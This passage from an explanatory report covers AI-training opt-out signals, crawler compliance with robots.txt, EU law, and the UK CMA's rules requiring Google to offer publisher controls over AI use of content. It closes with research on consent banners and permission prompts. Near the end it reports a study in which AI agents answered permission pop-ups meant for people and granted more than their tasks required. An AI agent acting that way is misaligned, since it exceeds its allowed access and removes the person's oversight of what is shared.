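| Google | Early 2027 | Google treats it as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that name |
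| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Microsoft respects the refusal, and lets sites state a separate preference about grounding |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | OpenAI respects the refusal, and existing rules for its crawlers still apply |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has begun | Anthropic respects the refusal |

The companies justify the signal mostly by saying it saves site operators work. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that operators have had to identify each provider's crawlers and keep separate rules for them. Google told Schwartz (2026, *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*) that publishers, civil society groups and regulators had asked for an easier method. It also argued that sites could benefit from the IETF's definition of training now, while debate continues over the rest of the vocabulary.

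That last argument doesn't explain why the signal covers only training. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) notes that the group has also provisionally agreed on most of its definition of search. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, thinks Google and Microsoft, which together hold nearly the whole web search market, could have made "search: yes; AI training: no" easy to declare. She adds that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference (when a model answers questions), which the signal doesn't address.

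Cooper also criticises how the companies presented the draft. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The AIPREF group had considered its own two drafts but not yet this one. But she expects that the draft's formal status may hardly matter if sites rewrite their files for the four largest companies. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition on publishing standards, went further and called this approach "the antithesis" of a standards process (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*).

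Because of how Google interprets the signal, a publisher that refuses only training will also lose grounding in the Gemini assistant, and with it any links and visits from Gemini's answers. The publisher can avoid this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that also permits Gemini training, so Google still offers no way to get links from Gemini while refusing training. Microsoft's plan shows that a company can offer separate controls for training and grounding, although Microsoft warns that refusing grounding may make a site less visible in its AI products.

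Another weakness is that the signal affects only companies that read it. Meta has not committed to it. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents independent publishers, called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying pages from other scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. A report on AI opt-outs from the RFC Editor, which publishes the IETF's documents, explains the underlying difficulty: a preference in robots.txt applies to a location and is visible when a crawler visits, but the company that eventually uses the page may have had nothing to do with the crawler.

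Labels inside a file partly avoid this problem. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, describes fields in an image's metadata that can express a preference on data mining and stay with the image when somebody copies it. IPTC found that the various signals on a site overlap inconsistently, so one company may see a refusal that another does not.

### How many sites use purpose-specific rules

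Counting the sites that refuse Google-Extended gives a rough idea of how many distinguish between purposes at Google. Rijo's explainer on the token collects surveys by the Reuters Institute, the AI detection company Originality.ai and the software vendor BuzzStream:

| Survey | Sample | Refuse Google-Extended | Refuse OpenAI's training crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, end of 2023 | Most widely used news sites in ten countries | 24% | 48% |
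| Originality.ai, 2024 | Top 1,000 websites | 13.6% | 35.7% |
| BuzzStream, December 2025 | 100 leading UK and US news sites | 46% | 62% |

The samples are too different to show a trend, but in each of them fewer sites refuse Google than OpenAI. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 97% of the sites that refused Google also refused OpenAI, so about a quarter of all the sites refused OpenAI but not Google. Some publishers probably worried that refusing Google-Extended would hurt their place in Google's search results. Google's documentation did not state until February 2024, after that survey, that the token had no effect on inclusion or ranking. The gap is smaller in BuzzStream's figures. BuzzStream also found that 58% of the US publishers refused Google-Extended, compared with 29% of the British ones.

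Some sites explicitly allow Google-Extended. An analysis of Cloudflare data from 31 August 2026 found 267 rules that allowed it and 572 that refused it.

These figures don't show how many sites set different rules for OpenAI's crawlers depending on their purpose. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (November 2026), most earlier studies treated "AI crawler" as one class or looked mainly at training. The study takes a random sample of young companies that sell software to businesses. It checks the rules for each crawler separately and groups the crawlers into search, user requests and training, based on their operators' documentation. This is the right way to count, because a site that blocks GPTBot but allows OAI-SearchBot has a different policy from one that blocks both.

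The study also classifies each refusal by how it arose. A general rule against all crawlers keeps GPTBot out, but it is weak evidence of what the owner thinks of training. Sometimes the owner hasn't written the rule. In Cloudflare's Content Signals format, a site can state one preference for search, another for giving its pages to AI models as input, and a third for training. Cloudflare said it would put such a line into robots.txt files that it runs on customers' behalf. A count of those lines would therefore partly measure Cloudflare's defaults.

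Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a publisher's traffic. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman found that news publishers that blocked them lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks. Google-Extended was only one of the crawlers they studied, so the loss doesn't contradict Google's statement about ranking. The loss suggests that more publishers may want to block AI crawlers than do.

### Whether crawlers obey

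*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested three kinds of robots.txt instruction: a minimum delay between requests, a limit to certain parts of the site, and a ban on all crawling. To measure obedience to the complete ban, the researchers divided a crawler's requests for robots.txt by its total requests. A crawler that obeys should fetch only that file, which gives a score of 1.

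Crawlers complied most often with the request to wait and least often with the strictest instruction, complete refusal. Part of this difference could be accidental, since a crawler that visits rarely will appear to wait even if it never read the request. Still, the result is bad for sites that rely on refusal.

Crawlers for search engine optimisation, which collect data on how sites rank, complied more than any other type. AI assistants and AI search crawlers followed closely, which surprised the researchers because press reports had suggested otherwise. A company's stated policy did not reliably predict its crawler's compliance. BrightEdge's crawler, for instance, had low compliance, although the company says it respects robots.txt.

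*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises two earlier studies. One found moderate compliance with robots.txt among AI crawlers, with some of the violations due to impersonators, and the other found that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file. Such studies depend on crawlers identifying themselves and miss scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers, so the published rates probably describe the more compliant part of the traffic.

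A low share of requests for robots.txt isn't by itself evidence that crawlers disobey it. According to figures from the company ScalePost, reported by Abu-Fadel, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests for the file, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each property. A crawler may reuse its copy for 24 hours, so it can fetch the file once and then read thousands of pages. The average could still hide a crawler that never requests the file.

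BuzzStream found that 92.3% of leading news sites that refused Google-Extended still appeared in AI citations, but this does not show that Google ignored their refusals. BuzzStream counted citations in ChatGPT, AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as Gemini, and the token applies only to Gemini. Citations in Gemini alone would be better evidence. A site could refuse Google-Extended for a new page containing an invented fact, wait for Google to read the rule, and then ask Gemini about the fact. If Gemini repeated it and linked to the page, that would indicate that Google had ignored the refusal.

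Nobody can run such a simple test for training, because a model's output doesn't link to the pages it was trained on, and server logs record only the fetch. The evidence on compliance therefore shows whether crawlers stay out when a site refuses them, but almost nothing about whether pages crawled with permission for one purpose are used only for that purpose.

### Legal force in the EU

A robots.txt rule can have legal consequences even though it can't block anyone. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. The exception doesn't apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use, and for works online the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of how to reserve it. A company then needs permission or another exception to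 copy the work for mining. Article 3 gives research organisations a separate exception that rightsholders can't opt out of.

Springer objected to the shared signal because he reads Kelley's draft as permitting training unless a site refuses. The EU copyright directive already sets a similar default for commercial text and data mining, so publishers who dislike that default would have to change the directive as well as the draft. Keller and Thomson's vocabulary labels a site's preference "unknown" if the site doesn't state one, without treating that as permission or refusal.

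It can be less clear whether a particular line in robots.txt is a valid reservation. The directive gives the right to the rightsholder, but the server's operator decides what the file says. A freelance photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site can't edit its robots.txt. A rule for Google-Extended applies only to Google, so another company could argue that it reserves nothing against anyone else. The shared signal would help with that, but its definition of training covers only generative models. Mining under the directive includes many other kinds of analysis, so a publisher that relied on the signal alone might reserve less than the law allows.

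Article 53 of the EU's AI Act builds on this opt-out by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations under the copyright directive. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Cooper reports that its signatories include most of the largest American and European model companies, and that they commit to following sites' machine-readable preferences. Google says that the Code recognises robots.txt as a primary method of expressing these preferences. A company that hasn't signed must meet the Act's requirement in some other way.

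Under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission can also ask a provider for documents and other information it needs to assess compliance. It could use this power to ask Google how its training systems treat pages from sites that refused Google-Extended, which can't be determined from server logs.

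## A regulator's investigation: one Google crawler for search and AI

A regulator can demand internal documents from Google, which a publisher reading its own server log cannot do. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) demanded such documents before it imposed rules on the company in June 2026.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct, called conduct requirements. The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, after finding that Google's market power there was substantial and entrenched. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode because they are part of search. It does not cover the Gemini assistant, but the CMA could still regulate how Google uses pages in Gemini if it collected those pages for search.

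### Why publishers could not refuse

Publishers had three main ways to keep their pages out of Google's AI, and the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) found all of them inadequate. One of them, "noindex", removes a page from search, which few publishers can afford. One publisher estimated internally that losing all its traffic from ordinary search results would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscriptions.

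The "nosnippet" tag removes the extract under a site's search link. In a study Google published in February 2019, cutting the displayed text to roughly what "nosnippet" leaves reduced visits to publishers by 45%. Google was arguing against the EU's copyright directive at the time, and search had no AI features yet. The figure is therefore old, but Google had no reason to inflate it for the CMA's benefit.

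Blocking Google-Extended didn't hurt a site in search, but it didn't cover AI Overviews either. Publishers were also unsure what it did cover, and a few told the CMA that this was partly why they had left their content available. In Google's internal figures, fewer sites blocked Google-Extended than blocked similar crawlers such as GPTBot, which agrees with the surveys of robots.txt files.

Testimony in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search had already exposed this gap. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the testimony showed that Google could use a publisher's content for AI Overviews even if the publisher had opted out of training for Google's AI products. The US Justice Department also published an internal Google document from April 2024 about publisher controls in search. The CMA cited it as evidence that Google had been evaluating more detailed controls since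 at least then, nearly two years before it announced any.

Publishers could not easily work out how many clicks they were losing to the AI features. Google didn't tell them how often their pages appeared in AI Overviews, and its terms of service forbid the automated scraping of results that would have let them count for themselves. Google itself had run a randomised experiment showing that publishers got fewer clicks on a search when an AI Overview appeared, but the CMA removed the size of the drop from the published text as confidential.

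### From proposal to requirement

The CMA proposed its rules on 28 January 2026. The proposal would have let publishers refuse the use of their content for grounding in search, and for both training and grounding outside search. It would not have let them refuse its use in training the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode.

Many publishers objected to the omission. They feared that if they withheld an article from grounding, Google could fine-tune a search model on it instead and get some of the same benefit. Google replied that fine-tuning was unrelated to lost traffic. It also warned that a control could harm the publishers who used it, because the same models help rank pages, and a model not trained on a site's articles might assess their relevance less accurately.

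In later discussions, Google confirmed that it could exclude pages blocked through Google-Extended from further fine-tuning of the models used only to write AI answers in search. The CMA then added training, including fine-tuning, to the final requirement. Google later told the CMA that it didn't expect to need an additional control for this, so the original objection probably overstated the difficulty.

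On 18 March, while the CMA was still reviewing consultation responses, Google announced that it was developing a way for sites to opt out of AI features in search. It had earlier told the CMA that such a control would involve "massive complexity". The CMA took the announcement as a sign that the burden was unlikely to be high, and imposed the requirement on 3 June 2026. It was the first conduct requirement the CMA had imposed on any company, according to its short summary for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement*.

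### What Google has to do

The requirement covers four uses of a page that Google collected for search, but publishers get only two controls to govern them.

| Use of the page | Control |
|---|---|
| Training models for AI products outside search | Google-Extended |
| Grounding answers outside search, as in the Gemini assistant | Google-Extended |
| Training or fine-tuning the models behind AI features in search | Google-Extended, with wider effect than before |
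| Grounding AI Overviews and AI Mode | A separate control, for directories and single pages |

Google opposed page-level controls, arguing that it would have to keep recrawling pages to check for changes and that users would get inconsistent answers. The CMA had seen no evidence that more crawling would be necessary, and pointed out that Google already offers page-level controls for other purposes. A newspaper might be willing to have AI Overviews summarise its cinema listings but not its investigations. If it could decide only for the whole site, it would probably allow AI Overviews to summarise everything.

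Google must also not bypass a publisher's refusal. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* give the example of knowingly paying a third party to crawl a site that has opted out.

The requirement bars Google from punishing publishers for opting out. Google may not use a ranking signal meant to push their pages down in ordinary results, or change how those pages look in order to reduce clicks. A site that opts out should keep its snippets, which it would have lost by using "nosnippet".

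This ban is itself a purpose rule, and like most such rules it is hard to check from outside. Suppose a newspaper opts out and its ranking falls a month later. Google might have lowered it deliberately, or the fall might be a side effect of the clicks the newspaper lost from AI Overviews. Google told the CMA that fewer clicks could have a knock-on effect on traffic, and the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to control every such effect. To tell the two explanations apart, the CMA would have to examine Google's ranking system or internal messages.

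The rules apply to AI output shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Some publishers might worry that Google would lower their ranking in other countries if they opted out in the UK, so the CMA added a provision against that too.

### Who checks

Google had a month to give the CMA an implementation plan, including how it would technically monitor and enforce its internal policies. It must report on compliance every six months for the first year, and annually after that if the CMA is generally satisfied. Each report must include data on how many publishers use the controls and an explanation of how Google has avoided acquiring withheld content from other sources. The CMA expects Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version.

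Several publishers asked for an initial independent audit of how Google's systems treated their pages, before anyone relied on Google's reports. Google called third-party audits inefficient and disproportionate, and suggested that its internal processes should be enough. The CMA didn't require the initial audit, but kept the power to commission an expert report, demand documents or open an investigation if it has concerns.

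That makes the requirement much stronger than a line in robots.txt, because somebody outside Google can check what happens inside it. But the CMA will mostly start from Google's own account. A mistake that Google hasn't noticed, such as a training job that reads an old copy of the pages, wouldn't appear in Google's report, though the publishers' audit might have caught it.

### What remains outside the controls

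The CMA doesn't require Google to remove content that is already in a model. A newspaper with a long online archive can therefore use the training control mainly to protect what it publishes from now on.

Google may also use withheld articles that it finds in open datasets, provided the content was obtained legally. Many respondents wanted the CMA to ban this, because the legality of some datasets is contested. The CMA considered a ban unnecessary because anyone can use such datasets. This reasoning makes sense if the aim is to stop Google from exploiting its position in search, but less sense for a publisher that simply doesn't want Google to train on its work. That publisher would also have to block the crawlers that build the datasets, such as Common Crawl's CCBot, and blocking them wouldn't affect copies already released.

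Publishers can't make a separate choice for each AI feature in search. Some wanted to, because readers use AI Overviews and AI Mode differently. A publisher might feel it has to appear in AI Overviews, which are prominent on the results page, but want to stay out of AI Mode. Google argued that the two increasingly work as one product. The CMA thought separate choices could be effective, but worried that too many controls would make it harder for publishers to choose sensibly.

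### The free-riding argument

Outside search, publishers must still accept or refuse training and grounding together. Google told the CMA that separate choices would allow "free-riding", because publishers could accept grounding to keep their traffic while refusing the training that makes AI products possible.

Publishers answered that training and grounding serve different purposes, and that separate controls would let them negotiate over each. A publisher with a popular archive might want payment for training but accept links in return for grounding.

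Google is right that training needs somebody's content, and that a site that refuses still benefits from a model that others helped to build. But a site that accepts grounding gives Google current articles to base answers on and gets links in return. It isn't obvious why that exchange should also include training. OpenAI's separate crawlers already allow the arrangement that Google objects to.

The CMA kept the single control without relying on the free-riding argument. Its concerns outside search were that Google could exploit its search position against AI rivals and that publishers didn't understand Google-Extended. It had seen no evidence that addressing either concern required splitting the control.

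The final rules nevertheless permit something close to free-riding inside search. A publisher can list Google-Extended to refuse training, including for the search models, without using the separate grounding control. Its articles could still appear in AI Overviews with links, but they would no longer be used for grounding in the Gemini assistant.

### Separate crawlers or controls inside Google

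Many publishers and Cloudflare wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI instead. One proposal also divided AI crawling into training and grounding.

Supporters argued that crawler separation would be easier to verify. A publisher would see in its own logs how often Google came for each purpose, and could use that in negotiations. It could also block a crawler on its own server, without relying on a setting that Google designed and operates. The BBC, the Guardian Media Group and others also told the CMA that controls run by Google wouldn't give publishers confidence that Google was following their preferences. Google called separation an extreme structural remedy that would disrupt search without any tangible benefit to consumers. Microsoft, which competes with Google in search, also considered it disproportionate.

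When two remedies are equally effective, the law requires the CMA to choose the less onerous one. The CMA judged separate crawlers and improved controls "comparably effective", so the choice between them depended on cost.

The CMA reasoned that separate crawlers wouldn't remove the need to check what Google does internally, because Google could still pass pages from its search crawler to an AI system. In its consultation, the CMA had already noted that separate crawlers would need additional rules against recombining the data or using it for wider purposes. Somebody would have to monitor compliance with those rules too.

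This seems right about deliberate misuse, since a company that wanted to cheat would use the copy it already had. Separation seems more useful against accidents. With one crawler, every AI system that reads the collected pages has to find and apply the publisher's refusal. If the refusal gets lost on the way, as a customer's marketing refusal did at the bank BBVA, the system uses the page. With separate crawlers and separate stores, a refused page would reach the AI store only if an engineer moved it there. An auditor could look for such transfers more easily than for a missing check in one of many systems. But most of this advantage comes from keeping the stores apart, which Google could do after collecting the pages with a single crawler.

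### What separation would cost

The CMA relied on Google's estimates and its own calculations. All the yearly figures below are five-year averages except the one for electricity.

| Cost of separate crawlers | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running a second crawler and index | Over £150 million a year | Google |
| Costs to publishers, website hosts and delivery networks | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Google |
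| Data transfer costs to the same groups | At least £25 million to £50 million a year | CMA |
| Electricity for Google's additional crawling | £30 million to £45 million a year | CMA |

Google added that it would have to retrain its models on data from the new crawler, and cited training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars. It also claimed billions of pounds in lost opportunities while its engineers were busy. The CMA didn't examine these indirect costs in detail because the direct costs were enough to support its conclusion. Google described its estimates for the possible remedies as "directional only".

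The data transfer estimate shows how rough the CMA's own figures are. Google's index holds about 100 million gigabytes. OpenAI's crawlers operated at about 30% of Googlebot's scale in July 2025, so the CMA used 30% as a guide to how much a separate AI crawler might add. If that crawler fetched 30% of the index each month, it would transfer 30 million gigabytes a month, which would cost about $43 million a year at $0.12 per gigabyte. Counting four such years in a five-year period, discounting later costs and converting to pounds gives an average of roughly £25 million a year. Doubling the amount of data gives £50 million.

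Even the higher figure is less than a twentieth of a penny per page each year when spread over the hundreds of billions of pages in Google's index. Google's crawlers account for about 4% of web traffic, according to Cloudflare's data, so 30% more crawling would add a little over 1% to total traffic. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, and the Guardian Media Group said the additional load on their servers wouldn't be material. The CMA replied that small costs per publisher still add up, which is true, but the publishers who would pay them were largely the ones asking for separation.

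Cloudflare also objected that a site could reduce its load by blocking the AI crawler. The CMA answered that, under improved controls, Google would also have a reason to crawl less if a publisher refused a use that required extra visits. Duplicate crawling would mainly affect sites that allowed both uses. A site that found the load too high could refuse the AI crawler, though it might then no longer appear in AI answers.

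The electricity estimate has even less evidence behind it. The CMA started from the emissions of Common Crawl, a small operation, and multiplied its electricity use by more than 1,000 to match Google's volume of requests. It then adjusted for images and code, since text makes up only about 2% of an average page. The CMA called this method "highly illustrative", and any error in the starting figure would be multiplied too.

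Critics also pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers, but the CMA thought these were too small for a fair comparison. In May 2025, Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling, while Googlebot-Image made up 3.3% and Google's other crawlers 4.3%. The CMA took these shares from a Thunderbit blog post, which is a weak source for this point. But Cloudflare data in the CMA's consultation put Google's share at 45%, so the general picture is probably correct.

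OpenAI's crawlers are a better comparison than Google's smaller ones because of their scale in the CMA's figures. The Association of Online Publishers cited OpenAI and Microsoft as proof that separation is technically feasible. Separation is clearly feasible, but OpenAI didn't have to split an existing system that indexes the whole web.

The evidence supports the conclusion that separate crawlers would cost more than a new control, because Google would have to build a second system, whereas a control could mostly use the existing one. The size of the difference is very uncertain, since the largest figures came from Google, which opposed the remedy. If the CMA had found separation clearly more effective, it would have had to weigh that benefit against the extra cost, and it would have needed much better estimates.

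### What Google has delivered

Google first tested its opt-out for AI features in search with a small group of UK site owners, according to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*. It extended the opt-out to all websites worldwide on 31 August, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported. This went further than the CMA required, since its rules cover only what users in the UK see.

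New reports for site owners arrived on the same schedule. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) explains that they show how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, which pages appeared, and in which countries and on which dates. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* noted that they left out clicks. A publisher could therefore see how often an article had appeared in AI answers, but not whether anyone had followed the link.

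The CMA gave Google until 3 December 2026 to supply UK publishers with data on clicks and the click-through rate. Google must also mark visits that come from AI features, so that publishers can see whether these readers stay, subscribe or leave at once. The figures will combine all AI features in search. Publishers had asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but Google argued that these would be volatile and hard to compare over time.

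The lack of click data seems to have kept publishers from using the control. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the site Trusted Reviews, as saying "Everyone is holding off." *The Economist* hadn't tested it by then either. In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, the general manager of Reuters Digital had complained in June about the missing data.

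On 10 November, Abu-Fadel said that publishers still had no click data and that Google hadn't confirmed whether publishers outside the UK would ever get it. Two days after the December deadline, it was unclear whether Google had met it. The page-level control for grounding in search is due by 3 March 2027, because Google said it needed nine months to build it. Until then, a publisher that wants to experiment on a few articles has to use a less precise control.

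### Whether publishers can afford to use it

Even with good data, a publisher that opts out alone takes a risk, because Google can base its answer on a competitor's article about the same event and link to that instead. When the CMA assessed the harm to users, it expected AI answers to stay good after some sites opted out, because Google's index is so large that it probably contains substitutes. But if Google can easily replace a publisher's article, the publisher has little to bargain with.

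The CMA expected Google to make deals with important publishers to keep their content, and thought the control could discipline Google even if few sites used it. This is plausible for a newspaper with exclusive reporting, but less so for a product review site.

Google can also reward publishers for staying in. In July, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google* (Tobitt, 2026) cited reports that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. The CMA expressly allows Google to promote the benefits of its AI features and to negotiate agreements with publishers about how they use the controls. A deal that pays for access to AI answers could hardly work otherwise. But one legal basis for the requirement is a power to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside search.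 If the payments became so large that most publishers felt unable to refuse them, they would be hard to reconcile with that power.

Abu-Fadel reported that David Buttle, who founded the publishers' coalition SPUR, told Digiday he suspects Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they keep allowing AI use without payment. Google has recently made links in its AI answers more prominent, which could support Buttle's view. But the CMA also hoped for this when it argued that Google would treat publishers better if they could really refuse.

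The CMA has said it will monitor deals and traffic, and may bring forward further measures on a "fair exchange of value" if publishers still can't get reasonable terms. Several publishers wanted it to start work on payment terms immediately.

### The European Commission's case

The European Commission is examining the same practice under EU competition law. In 2025 the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the Commission that AI Overviews were reducing publishers' traffic, readership and revenue. The alliance argued that most publishers couldn't keep their content out of AI Overviews without disappearing from Google Search, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

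The Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025. It said it would examine whether Google was using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately and without letting them refuse unless they also gave up appearing in Google Search. It was still gathering evidence in August 2026, when it sent out a questionnaire.

The CMA could impose its requirement without proving that Google had broken the law, because designation is enough under the UK's new regime. The Commission has to prove that Google abused a dominant position, which usually takes years. If it succeeds, it can fine Google for past conduct, whereas the UK requirement applies only to future conduct. Google's worldwide release of the new control may make the Commission's case harder to argue for the period after August 2026, since publishers in the EU can now refuse AI Overviews and stay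 in search.

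## Experiments and surveys with people: what a consent or permission prompt conveys

Publishers can ask an employee to study the many controls that worried the CMA. But most consent requests go to individuals who are busy with something else, and researchers have tested how these people respond to more detailed choices.

### Cookie banners

Cookies are small files that let a website, or an advertising company working with it, recognise a visitor's browser. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested cookie consent banners on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce website between November 2018 and March 2019. Most visitors to the site came from a search engine, looking for product information.

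In one of three experiments, 36,530 visitors each saw one of nine notices. Some notices had at most two buttons. Others had a checkbox for each purpose, such as analytics or marketing, or for each company involved. The boxes started out ticked for some visitors and empty for others.

With pre-ticked boxes, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything. With empty boxes, fewer than 0.1% did, and only 1% to 4% allowed even one purpose or company. Acceptance of marketing cookies was 7.3% with pre-ticked boxes and 0.6% with empty ones. In an earlier study of 300 people, about 3% were willing to accept such cookies. If that figure is roughly right, the pre-ticked boxes recorded consent from people who didn't want marketing cookies, while the empty ones missed some who would have agreed.

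Many visitors left within seconds, which lowers all these percentages. Among those who answered a list of purposes, 84% accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, and 0.2% did when the boxes were empty. Data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to websites, showed a similar gap (99% against 6%) across about three million answers on 2,000 sites.

The researchers also asked visitors what they thought "decline" would do. Of the 94 who answered, 28 expected to lose access to the site and 17 expected parts of it to stop working. Only four explicitly said they could keep using the site. Very few visitors took the survey, so these numbers are only illustrative. If someone believes that refusing means leaving, a click on "accept" is better evidence that they want to read the page than that they agree to tracking. Their consent is then bundled with access to the site, even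 if the site would have let them refuse and stay.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) followed 40 people in the United States during their normal browsing. A browser extension added consent pop-ups in eight designs to the websites they visited, showing each design until the participant had answered it four times, for a total of 1,280 answers.

| Change to the pop-up's first page | Change in "accept all", in percentage points |
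|---|---|
| Remove the "reject all" button | +22 to +23 |
| Add a list of purposes | −9 |
| Add a list of companies | −20 |
| Add both lists | −12 |

The lists made people less likely to accept everything, but only 17 of the 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies. The list of companies may have put people off for reasons unrelated to purpose, since the researchers deliberately included foreign firms and names that looked like random characters.

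Afterwards, 11 participants said their answers did not match their ideal preferences, and another 11 agreed only somewhat that they did. Some felt a pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on its second page. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list, so the general public would probably do no better.

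Regulators and courts have acted on some of these designs. The Court of Justice ruled out pre-ticked boxes in *Planet49* in 2019, and *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine for Google over a choice that appeared only after users clicked past the first page. It also cites a manual check of 300 news outlets in which 43% of the banners obstructed visitors, for example by making it harder to refuse. Such enforcement can make refusing as easy as accepting, but it doesn't give people a reason to study each listed purpose.

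### From installation to the moment of use

Android phones once asked for all of an app's permissions when the user installed it. In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied whether people noticed and understood these requests. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite that study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* as part of the evidence that people granted too many or too few permissions because of poor understanding, misleading interfaces or fatigue.

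Even a user who understood the list of permissions would not have known when the app would use each one. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) recorded the circumstances in which apps made requests during ordinary use. They analysed these using contextual integrity, the idea that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on the setting. A map app that reads someone's location while they follow a route is doing what they expect, but if it reads their location overnight with the screen off, it is using the same permission for something they may never have considered.

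Smartphone platforms have since largely converged on runtime prompts, as Wu and colleagues describe. These appear when an app first needs something, so the user can often guess the reason from what is on the screen. But a later request may come in different circumstances. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues proposed a model that would prompt the user again only when the context had changed. The most useful clues were which app was in the foreground and whether the app making the request was visible. Software can check these clues but can't check the purpose of a request, so they serve as a substitute for it.

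An AI agent weakens both clues because it works mostly out of sight and does many jobs. On a phone, it may even answer the prompt itself. The title *["Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently]* is one description of the result.

A 2026 paper describes tests in which researchers inserted artificial permission pop-ups into five Android apps that agents were operating. The agents did not consistently grant only what the task required, and their decisions changed with the task and with which app appeared to be requesting permission. When an agent responds to a prompt designed for a person, that person never sees it and so learns nothing from it.

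### What people let an agent share

Runtime prompts suit an app that needs the camera and little else, but an agent may need many items for one request. Suppose the mailbox assistant has to open 30 messages before it finds the invoice. A single prompt for the whole mailbox would cover the medical letters as well as the invoice. Answering 30 prompts would take longer than searching by hand, and the owner would probably stop reading them.

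Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by a model, which users could barely inspect or control. Reducing the number of prompts matters for more than convenience, because people often grant too much access when prompts overwhelm them.

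To study what people would want an agent to do with their data, Wu and colleagues asked 203 participants in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant in the year 2049. Each answered 20 permission questions about requests such as planning a trip or filing taxes. For each piece of data, they could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that occasion only. In five questions, the researchers added data the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that this might happen.

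Almost all participants (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once. They agreed to share it about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the task needed it, and about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. Better explanations might correct the mistakes, but they wouldn't help people who knowingly share unnecessary data. However, the data was imaginary, so participants risked nothing by sharing it, and people may be more careful with their own bank details.

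The answers also depended on the use. Participants chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests and 22% of financial ones. For travel, they chose it for 44% of requests involving a calendar but only 18% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans. A single standing permission for "travel" would therefore not match many people's preferences.

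### Predicting the answer

If people dislike prompts but have fairly stable preferences, software could learn those preferences and answer for them. Wu and colleagues built a predictor to do this. They gave a language model a participant's earlier answers and a short description of the person, and a second program added recommendations based on people who had answered similarly.

The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered about a quarter of the requests, so a person would still have to answer the rest.

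Always predicting permission would have been correct about 69% of the time, because people agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the predictor did slightly worse, at 66.9%. With answers from one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. Even with the full history, it wrongly allowed about 15% of the sharing that people had refused.

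The test also left out many of the harder cases, because it counted only "always" and "never" answers. For more than half of the requests for necessary data, participants chose a one-time answer, meaning they wanted the assistant to ask again. A predictor trained on people who overshare could also easily learn to share too much. The analysis appears to have excluded unnecessary data, so it doesn't show whether the predictor would stop an agent from collecting too much.

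Accuracy varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. For one person who readily shared data for travel and health but refused it for finance and shopping, predictions were correct only 49% of the time. Accuracy was also low for payment details, at 59.1%, and the predictor usually predicted a refusal when the person would have agreed. Wrongly refusing is safer than wrongly sharing, but it prevents an assistant from completing tasks that require payment, such as booking a flight.

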